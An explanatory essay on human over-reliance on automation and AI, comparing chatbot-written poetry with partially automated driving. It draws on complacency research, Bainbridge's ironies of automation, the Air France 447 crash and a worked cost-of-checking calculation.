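# Over-reliance on AI in creative and safety-critical work: poetry generation and automated driving

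## What over-reliance, complacency and technological overload mean

Over-reliance on AI means depending on it more than its performance on the task warrants. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment, and researchers now apply it to people who write or program with chatbots. People over-rely on AI for tasks as different as writing a poem and driving a car.

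Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a poem to read at her father's funeral. Within seconds it writes sixteen rhymed lines, smooth enough that she prints them. The poem might praise his years at sea when he never sailed, or it might contain no errors but be so generic that it would suit anyone's father. If she uses the chatbot for every poem after that, she may never find out whether she could have written one.

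In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its assistance system steering ran into the back of a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, and the system had failed to detect the trailer. The crash killed a family of three. The official investigation named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes.

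### Reliance, trust and over-reliance

A person relies on a machine when she lets it carry out a task or acts on what it tells her. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will do well. The two usually rise together, but a tired driver may distrust the car's steering and use it anyway, while a poet may think chatbots write excellent sonnets and never open one. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that other work can pull a person's attention away from monitoring a machine even when she trusts it little.

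Researchers disagree on whether over-reliance is a fault of trust or of behaviour. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mismatch between trust and capability, in which users place too much confidence in a system and skip their own checks. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses the word for excessive dependence and calls excessive trust "overconfidence". Behaviour is easier to study, since an observer can see what people do with a machine's output but mostly has to ask them about their trust. Either way, "excessive" needs a standard, and the natural one is how well the machine performs the task. Accepting every answer from a pocket calculator is not over-reliance, but accepting every answer from a chatbot that gets one in five wrong very likely is, unless the wrong answers do no harm.

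People can use a tool heavily without over-relying on it. De Souza Santos and colleagues use "dependence" to mean building a tool into a routine because it is useful, which they do not regard as harmful in itself. Most of what 119 software practitioners told them described this kind of dependence, in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had become a normal part of the job because they saved time. The researchers also saw signs of over-reliance in people who turned to a model before the documentation or a colleague. But the respondents generally kept verifying the model's output, so this looks more like dependence if over-reliance means skipping verification.

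People can also rely on automation too little. In a paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of a machine that would have helped "disuse". A driver who switches off emergency braking after two false alarms is an example of disuse. A warning label therefore doesn't solve the problem if it frightens people away from a good machine.

### Complacency and automation bias

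Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed or come to light late. Definitions vary, but Merritt and colleagues find that they generally share three conditions:

1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
2. She monitors it less often than some proper rate.
3. Performance suffers because of it.

The third condition, that something has gone wrong, makes complacency depend partly on luck. A driver who reads his phone for an hour on an empty road and gets home safely was not complacent under this definition, while a driver who does the same and crashes was. Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, and they point to researchers who instead compare how often a person checks with an optimal rate. This removes luck from the definition but requires working out the optimal rate.

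The effect on attention is better understood. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed a machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed its work. Two research teams moved the display to the centre of the screen, but this did not fix the problem, which seems to lie in how people divide their attention and not simply in where they look. Reliable machines generally make the problem worse. When one team varied the machine's reliability, people caught more failures with a less reliable machine, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

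Merritt and colleagues also gave 475 online respondents a new questionnaire and then asked how often they would check various machines in imagined situations. People who favoured close monitoring described less complacent behaviour (a correlation of −0.42), and their attitude to monitoring predicted this better than their general trust in machines alone. The result supports treating complacency and trust as different things, although answers about imagined situations are weak evidence of how often people really check machines.

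Automation bias is a decision-making error in which a person follows a machine's advice despite other available evidence, or fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A driver who follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign makes an error of commission. A driver who relies on a silent parking sensor and reverses into a post visible in the mirror makes an error of omission.

The line between automation bias and complacency is not firm. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and treat missing advice as a separate error. Merritt and colleagues count both omissions and commissions among the failures complacency produces. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combines complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. For most purposes,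 it is enough to ask whether the person failed to look or followed the machine despite having the evidence available.

### Lost skills and skills never learned

Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do mental work that a person would otherwise do unaided. A shopping list, for example, replaces memorizing what to buy, which people don't mind giving up. Offloading is harmful only if the person will someday need the ability without the tool, or valued having it.

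Over-reliance can cause skill decay or failure to acquire skill. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, a published poet might draft with a chatbot for five years and then struggle to finish a stanza alone. Failure to acquire skill means never learning the ability because a machine did the work during the learning period, as with a student who has used the chatbot since her first assignment and never learned to write a stanza herself. Researchers can detect decay by testing the same people before and after a period of chatbot use, but the student would show no decline on such a test. They would have to compare her with similar students who learned without the chatbot to detect the missing skill.

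The word "deskilling" tends to blur this distinction. Chalkidis and Søgaard use it for a threat they associate with cognitive offloading, and they argue that AI safety research has neglected the threat. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences found no papers on deskilling. The search would miss work that uses other words or appears in psychology journals, so it is better evidence of AI researchers' priorities than of what is known about deskilling.

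### Two senses of technological overload

"Technological overload" has no settled technical meaning. People use it for two complaints that sound like opposites.

One complaint about technology is that it gives people too many messages, alerts and outputs to check. Researchers who study technostress, the strain of working with digital technology, use the term "techno-overload" for technology that pushes people to work faster or longer. The "AI brain fry" described in a recent workplace survey is a similar idea. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, extends the idea to institutions and governments, arguing that the information and complexity AI adds wear down their capacity for sound decisions.

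The other complaint is that technology does so much that the person disengages. Ergonomists call this mental underload. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity is elastic and shrinks to fit a reduced workload. If they are right, a driver who has had little to do for half an hour has less attention available when it is suddenly needed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes symptoms such as longer and more frequent blinks and a wandering mind in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*. It warns that the problem persists even in drivers who understand the system's limits and resolve to stay alert.

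Excessive demands can lead to disengagement. A person with too much to do hands one task to a machine, and when the machine does it well, her remaining tasks take up her attention. According to the 2010 review, complacency occurs in this setting, where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Merritt and colleagues report an experiment in which complacency among operators with several tasks was greatest when the machine's reliability was high and constant, while reliability made no difference among operators with a single task. Lahlou argues that overloaded people are also less capable of the effortful thinking that critical judgement needs, though he draws on other people's research and does not test the claim himself.

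A programmer working with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, can develop approval fatigue in an afternoon. The agent asks permission before each risky step. She reads the first requests carefully, but by the fortieth she is clicking "approve" while answering her email. On paper, she still provides human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system with the ability and authority to correct or stop it.

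Complacency can also arise without overload. A driver alone on an empty motorway has no competing task, yet their attention may still wander. This is hard to reconcile with the view that complacency needs competing tasks, unless daydreaming counts as one. The remedies also differ, because the programmer needs fewer requests while the driver may need more to do.

### The levels of driving automation

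SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, distinguishes six levels of driving automation. The newest edition of its scheme, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes them largely by what the human still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most, such as emergency braking | Drive |
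| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drive, supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions in which humans can drive | Nothing |

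The level describes the feature in use, not the car, so one vehicle can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in the next street. "Partial automation" means Level 2, and Levels 4 and 5 are driverless operation. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, as Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*. Partial automation is far more common. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites a Chinese ministry figure from July 2026 of 70.5% penetration for Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles.

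For the person in the driver's seat, the main divide is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the chart in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), someone using a Level 2 feature is driving, even if her feet are off the pedals and she is not steering, while someone using a Level 3 feature is not driving. The US road safety agency NHTSA summarizes Levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor." A Level 2 system does not have to warn anyone of a problem; *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* stresses that the human is supposed to notice it and take over. Carmakers have not always made the divide clear to buyers. City News Service mentions Chinese marketing for "L2.9 smart driving", a level that does not exist.

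A takeover is when a person resumes control from an automated system. At Level 3 an alert normally prompts the takeover, but at Level 2 the driver may have to notice a hazard, such as a stalled lorry, without one. People who have been watching a system rather than operating it tend to intervene more slowly or less well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is central to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation can make the human's remaining job harder.

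SAE's levels describe the role a design assigns to the human, regardless of what she does. According to SAE International's 2021 edition, a driver who ignores the road "still has the role of driver". Complacency is the gap between that role and the driver's behaviour. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi can sleep without being complacent, because her role doesn't include monitoring.

### Poetry and driving as tasks

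| | A poem from a chatbot | A car with partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Usually small: a dull or false line, some embarrassment | Up to death, including the deaths of other people |
| Time to notice it | Minutes to years, perhaps never | Often seconds |
| Is there a correct answer? | Not for the poem as a whole, though facts and strict forms allow a check | Mostly: stay in the lane, hit nothing |
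| Must the person step in? | No. She can revise the poem later, or throw it away | Yes, at any moment and possibly without warning |

The entries have exceptions. A false line does more harm at a funeral than in a birthday card, and the driver's duty to step in disappears at Level 4. But the contrast still affects what anyone can measure. A crash has a time and a place, so investigators can ask what the driver was doing 13 seconds earlier. The faults of machine-written verse may not show in any single poem. Homogenization, the growing similarity among works by different people or from different models, shows only when someone compares a great many poems.

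The definition of complacency also fits driving better than poetry. It assumes a proper rate of checking, and at Level 2 the driver's role is to supervise all the time. There is no set standard for how closely a person should read a poem she asked a chatbot to write, because that depends on what she wanted. If she needed a few cheerful lines for a card, the chatbot may well be good enough to rely on completely. But complete reliance would not be warranted if she wanted to become a poet, however good the chatbot's poems became, because she would need to do the writing herself.

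## The case that reliance leaves people unable to take over

The best-known argument that automation weakens the person who supervises it is more than forty years old and comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what job remains for a human operator when a machine runs the plant in normal conditions and she must take over in abnormal ones. Her answer was that the job gets harder while the operator gets worse at it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

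1. Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they know how to automate.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not automate. She must also watch the machine and step in when it fails.
3. Stepping in takes skill and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and people acquire both by running the plant.
4. The operator no longer runs the plant.

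The operator is therefore least prepared when she is most needed, and even her old level of skill might not be enough. By the time she has to take control of the plant, something has usually gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so Bainbridge argues that she should be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to make her less skilled and busier.

A more reliable machine can leave its operator less able to take over, because she gets less practice at handling failures. If the machine fails only once in ten years, the first real failure she handles may destroy the plant. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training one.

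The operator is asked to check that the computer is doing the job properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than she does. It takes more factors into account than she can, and faster, so she cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear why hers should decide whether the results are acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge writes. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

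Bainbridge still sees a place for automation. She recommends an automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure does its damage within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if nobody can make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her argument matters most when the process has to keep going and a person has a little time to rescue it, as with her example of an aircraft in flight. A car in the fast lane is similar, though its driver may have less time than a pilot. Writing a poem involves no such rescue, but the third step of her argument, that people get the skill by doing the work, also applies to poetry.

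### Attention, awareness and memory

Bainbridge's argument relies on three psychological mechanisms. They work over different periods, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The first is attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore has to be left to an alarm, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also warned against making the machine fail more often to keep the operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it.

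People can also shift their attention to the tasks they do by hand, as Parasuraman and Manzey described in their 2010 review. Merritt and colleagues note that this may be a rational strategy when the machine is very reliable, even though it delays or prevents the discovery of errors.

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone can look at the right display and still lack it. In the 1990s, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris linked its loss to the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge had described much the same thing as the operator's "working storage", which holds predictions and decisions about the process as well as raw readings. This takes time to build, and Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was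 doing. An operator who must act at once after an hour of watching has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Similarly, a driver who has just looked up from his phone has to find out whether the van behind him is too close for hard braking, which a driver who had been steering might already know.

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) review 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and describe the same trade-off. Higher levels of automation reduce the workload people feel, but risk lower situation awareness and more missed failures. Most of the research concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and Vu and colleagues warn against applying it directly to office work.

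The third mechanism is memory, which works over months and years. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator needs very few actions to move a plant's output smoothly to a new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. She argues that without practice, the experienced operator comes to resemble the novice. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because what they learn there has little connection to the rest of the job. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

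Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) make the memory argument more specific in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Citing earlier research, they point out that skills requiring a lot of thought fade more than largely physical ones. A person can also stop practising part of a task while still performing the task. A surgeon who operates every week with a machine's guidance sees her patients do well and has no reason to suspect that she has become worse at choosing a technique herself. A surgeon who had not operated for five years would at least know she was rusty. This is a theoretical argument, but studies of pilots and of doctors performing colonoscopies have tested parts of it.

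A loud alarm gets a distracted person's attention, but she still has to work out what has happened in the last ten minutes. A longer warning might give her time to do that. Neither the alarm nor the extra time will help if she has forgotten how to do the task or never learned it.

### An experiment on missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation-induced complacency harms performance. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports their two experiments, with 40 people in total, on a simple computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same laboratory, describes the main set-up in detail, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

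Each participant did two jobs by hand, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at the right level. A computer did a third job, watching four gauges for faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge's off-centre pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the manual tasks, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

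The groups differed in how the computer's reliability behaved over time:

| Group | Faults the computer caught, out of 16 in each ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 |
| Constant, low | 9 |
| Variable | Alternately 14 and 9 |

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in how many of the faults the computer missed they caught in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven ten-minute periods that followed. The variable group was catching more than 80% after the fourth period, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

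The two groups had performed about equally well when they did all the tasks by hand, so the gap does not reflect a difference in ability. Extra practice at catching faults does not explain it either, because the constant-low participants had seven faults to catch in every period, more than the variable group had on average, and did no better than the constant-high participants, who had two. In this study, performance depended on whether reliability was constant rather than how high it was. Merritt and colleagues' summary, that complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant, therefore goes a little beyond this result. However, 24 people in small subgroups might be too few to reveal a real difference between high and low reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability, reasoning that people who meet a machine that always behaves the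 same way form an early opinion of it and stop revising it.

In the other 1993 experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people were very good at catching failures. This supports the idea that attention moves to competing tasks. It does not support the stronger claim that people are incapable of monitoring, although 30-minute sessions with frequent faults are a weak test of the effects of boredom.

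A separate experiment in the 1992 report did not support the memory mechanism. The researchers automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes, handed it back, and repeated the cycle four times. When the participants returned to manual control, they performed no worse than people who had never had the automation. Ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade, so the result is weak evidence about skill loss over a pilot's career, but it suggests that a brief handover to a machine is fairly harmless in itself.

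The computer monitoring the gauges also missed at least one fault in eight, which made it much less reliable than the machines people worry about, such as modern autopilots. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could still limit performance at a reliability of 99% or more, but they did not test this.

### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 is a standard example of pilots who could not take over from their automation. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Search teams raised the flight recorders from the sea floor 23 months after the crash, and BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight. It published its final report in July 2012.

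The autopilot was flying the aircraft at about 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to rest, shortly after 2:00. Of the two co-pilots who remained, the less experienced had the role of pilot flying and the other monitored. At 2:10:05 the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on one display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft also switched to a back-up control mode without the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

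At that point only the speed readings were wrong. The emergency procedure for this relied on setting a suitable nose angle and thrust, but neither co-pilot called for it. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds while moving the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds. He then read through the system's messages, none of which identified the problem. He noticed they were climbing and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the climb continued.

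The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. It began again at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42, with the aircraft dropping at around 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The system discarded its readings of the wings' angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without those readings it gave no warning. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by pulling up again, which silenced it. None of the three men identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, four minutes and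 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The autopilot disconnected in turbulence, near the upper limit of the aircraft's range, leaving control to two men who had never had in-flight training in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. BEA concluded that training did not make up for "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". The stick movements also resemble those of Bainbridge's unpractised operator. According to BEA, they were so large that they kept the aircraft rolling. The captain, who had missed the first minute and a half, illustrates the out-of-the-loop problem. He would have had to question the co-pilots to work out what had happened, and there was no time.

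Reliance on the automation may have misled the pilot flying even after the autopilot disconnected. Two guidance bars on his display that show where to point the nose disappeared and came back several times, and at one point they indicated that he should pitch up. BEA thought he probably followed them. It also thought he might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was nearly true in the normal control mode.

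But the accident is weaker evidence for complacency. The autopilot signalled its disconnection and the crew spotted the lost speeds almost at once, so inattention did not make them miss the failure. BEA's list of causes includes the lack of training, poor management of surprise, no clear display of the speed fault and a stall warning that was easy to doubt, but it does not mention complacency or over-reliance. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and it may have drowned out other information.

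The accident doesn't establish skill decay either, because the co-pilots' training had never covered flying by hand at high altitude. This is closer to a failure to acquire the skill, and it happened partly because the automation was so dependable that the industry saw little need to teach it. An internal Air France safety review did find that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities, which fits decay better but could also reflect weak initial training.

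One crash also cannot show how often reliance ends this way. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise often failed to apply the procedure too. They tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, yet they stayed close to their flight path. BEA thought many crews might have ignored the first brief warnings, as this one did. The lack of preparation was therefore widespread but usually not fatal.

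One of BEA's 41 recommendations was that European regulators require regular practice in manual handling near and during a stall, including at high altitude. Bainbridge had proposed frequent simulator practice for the same kind of emergency in 1983, but she noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. BEA added that pilots in a simulator more or less know what is coming, so the exercise leaves out the surprise.

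### Why generative AI may extend the problem

An autopilot that meets conditions it cannot handle will typically disconnect, as it did over the Atlantic. Macnamara and colleagues contrast this with AI assistants, which take part in the expert's own decisions. A chatbot that lacks the information to answer often answers anyway, in its usual confident prose. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and warned about controllers that compensate for a fault so well that nobody sees it until it is out of control. The funeral poem that praises the years at sea of someone who never sailed is a small failure of this kind, since the false line rhymes as well as the true ones and is therefore easy to miss.

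Fluent AI answers may also discourage people from looking for alternatives. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that when a language model gives a coherent recommendation, a doctor puts less effort into thinking of alternatives and so is more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically. The idea is plausible, but their article is an editorial and does not test it.

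There is better evidence that wrong advice does harm. Vaishya and Vaish cite an experiment by Kücking and colleagues (2026) in which correct AI recommendations helped clinicians make diagnoses, while incorrect ones made them less accurate. This is automation bias, but it does not show that the clinicians had lost any skill or that polished wording persuaded them. It does cast doubt on the assumption that a qualified person who reviews each recommendation will filter out the mistakes, since the recommendation can distort the review. Vaishya and Vaish also report that wrong AI prompts in radiology and pathology have led doctors to reverse correct diagnoses.

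The other concern is that people may stop practising the judgement they need to check the AI. Older automation mostly carried out decisions or supplied information for them, but generative AI can also make them. Vaishya and Vaish write that a surgical navigation system can show where an implant is, while an AI system may tell the surgeon where it should be. If Macnamara and colleagues are right that thinking skills fade faster than physical ones, people will also lose this judgement sooner than a pilot loses the physical skill of handling the controls.

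Beginners face a greater risk. An experienced surgeon can check the machine's answer against her own judgment. Vaishya and Vaish imagine a trainee who receives the classification of a fracture and a plan for fixing it before he has studied the scans. He may become very good at verifying answers without learning how to produce one. Macnamara and colleagues add that his results would probably look excellent as long as the assistant was available, so neither he nor his teachers would notice what he hadn't learned until he had to work without it.

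The same could happen to a poet, although the consequences are milder. Anyone who knew the dead man can strike out the invented years at sea. It is harder to notice that a line is correct but lifeless, and people may learn to notice this partly by writing and fixing lifeless lines of their own. A writer who has always started from a chatbot's draft might not notice the problem, and would then see no reason to take over.

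Some practitioners now apply Bainbridge's argument to office workers who supervise AI agents, as in *AI and the ironies of automation*. The parallel is close in that an agent can work faster than its supervisor can read. But office workers can often stop the agent and think, which weakens the parallel, since Bainbridge observed that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

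### "Complacency" as a label after the accident

Critics of this research object that "complacency" may mean only that someone missed something. An investigator who knows the outcome can always find a gauge the operator should have checked. The 1992 report itself called the term poorly defined. It quoted a manual for classifying incidents in NASA's aviation reporting system, which defined complacency partly by an "unjustified assumption" that the system was in a satisfactory state, but any such assumption looks unjustified after a crash.

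*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers in the field tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability to be eliminated or controlled. The paper presents this variation as an asset without which few of the field's usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work at all. Someone who looks only at accidents will count the times an operator departed from the expected behaviour and failed, but miss the times a similar departure prevented an accident.

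Experiments answer part of the objection because researchers can make their predictions before seeing the results. Parasuraman and colleagues decided in advance when the computer would miss a fault. They gave some people a machine whose reliability stayed constant and others one whose reliability varied, and predicted which group would catch fewer faults. Eye-tracking studies go further by recording where people look, whether or not anything goes wrong. Even in a real crash, some of the evidence can be independent of the outcome. For example, the driver in Jiangxi would have had his hands off the wheel even if the lane had been empty.

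Bainbridge's argument places the mistake with whoever designed the job, not with the operator. If even a highly motivated person cannot watch a quiet display for an hour, an operator's failure to do so is no sign of laziness or complacency. On this reading, telling her to pay more attention does not address the cause.

The experiments cannot establish how often a person should check. Parasuraman and colleagues told their participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so someone who missed a few faults on the gauges because she was keeping the target centred may have been complacent or just following instructions.

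## The case that relying on a good machine is reasonable

People who defend relying on machines point out that attention is limited. Someone who checks everything a good machine does has less time for work the machine cannot do, so it may be better to let a few errors through.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued around 2000 that missed failures alone cannot prove complacency, since even an ideal operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Anyone who calls an operator complacent should first state the best rate of checking and then show that the operator checked less often.

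### Offloading as an ordinary part of thinking

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, use the term "cognitive offloading" broadly, to include both tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Lenz (2026), in *Cognitive offloading*, considers it a misconception to associate offloading only with AI and contrast it with older skills such as reading and writing.

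According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, external reminders can cut memory errors in experiments to a tenth or less. Offloading also frees the mind for other things. In an experiment described in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, saving a list of words on a computer made it easier to learn another list, because the saved words interfered less. The same paper cites evidence that people set more reminders as a task gets harder, which suggests that they offload with some judgement.

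*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from Risko and Gilbert's work, that people should hand a task to a tool when doing it in their heads would take more effort than using the tool.

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that everyone would call the same rotation thinking if it happened inside the skull, and that its location should make no difference.

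Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and carries it everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another visitor, Inga, recalls it. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

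If Clark and Chalmers are right, finding that someone performs worse without her reliable tool proves little, since she would also perform worse without part of her brain. They accept that a tool can break or go missing, but people also lose some capacities when they sleep or get drunk. They require only that the tool is generally there when its user needs it. Bainbridge was worried about the exceptions, when the machine stops working and the person has to rescue the plant.

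A chatbot resembles Otto's notebook only in part. Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, finds the information easily, accepts it automatically and consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Nobody ever accepted the invented years at sea in the funeral poem, so the poem lacks the last feature, although Clark and Chalmers doubt that this one is essential. Automatic acceptance is a bigger problem for a defence of reliance. It means that a chatbot would count as part of a user's mind partly because she had stopped questioning it, which is close to what researchers on automation bias warn against.

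A tool can meet these conditions and still be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook has the wrong address. Their argument is about where the mind ends, so it cannot show that a particular tool deserves trust.

In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark still predicts that people will routinely extend their minds with more personalized AI systems, provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. But White, Clark and colleagues (2025) find in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* that the classic conditions, including trust, fit poorly with smart homes and classrooms that learn about people and operate in the background. Otto knows when he is consulting his notebook, but people may not notice when they are relying on these systems.

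### When checking pays

Moray and Inagaki's demand for a best rate of checking leads to a short calculation. Suppose a machine's output contains an error with probability *p*, and a check catches an error with probability *d*. An error that gets through costs *L*, and each check costs *c*. The average loss per output is then:

- *p* × *L* without a check
- *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* with a check, because the person pays for every check and still suffers the errors she misses

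Checking is worthwhile when it lowers the average loss, which happens when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Here *p* is the error rate, *d* is the chance of catching an error, *L* is the harm an error causes, and *c* is the burden of checking.

Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, and a person who spends one minute checking each output catches 80% of the errors. Checking saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 1,250 minutes, or nearly 21 hours. Someone who skips the check when an error would waste an hour is therefore saving time, not over-relying on the machine.

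The numbers in the next table are also invented.

| Case | Chance of an error | Chance that a check catches it | Cost of a check | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak line in a birthday poem | 1 in 2 | 50% | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| False claim in a funeral poem | 1 in 5 | 90% | 1 minute | About 6 minutes |
| Hazard missed during a minute of assisted driving | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 1 minute | 125,000 minutes |

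A weak line in a birthday poem probably does too little harm to justify 20 minutes of checking, so the sender can reasonably leave it in. A poet who hopes to publish would consider a weak line much more harmful and should look for it. For almost anyone, catching the false claim at the funeral is worth a minute's reading.

Watching the road is worthwhile if the average loss from a missed hazard exceeds the threshold of 87 days, or about 125,000 minutes. A person with 40 years left to live would lose about 21 million minutes by dying. Even if only one missed hazard in a hundred were fatal, the average loss would be about 210,000 minutes, so watching would be worthwhile. But if the car missed hazards a thousand times less often, the threshold would rise to 125 million minutes and watching would be a waste of time. This is roughly the argument for driverless operation.

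A driver also has to be looking when the hazard appears, whereas the daughter can check the funeral poem at any point before the service with the same chance of catching the error. If the driver glances up for an instant every 20 seconds and a hazard leaves her five seconds to react, she will catch about one in four hazards. The calculation gives little support to occasional checking on the road, so she has to keep watching or use a system that doesn't need her to.

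For simple memory tasks, psychologists can calculate exactly when using reminders is the best choice. *Intention offloading* describes a design in which participants earn 10 points for each item they remember unaided, or between 1 and 9 points per item if they use reminders. Someone who remembers 65% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders can expect 6.5 points per item from her own memory. She should choose reminders when they are worth 7 points or more per item. If she also chooses them at 5 points, she is relying on them too much.

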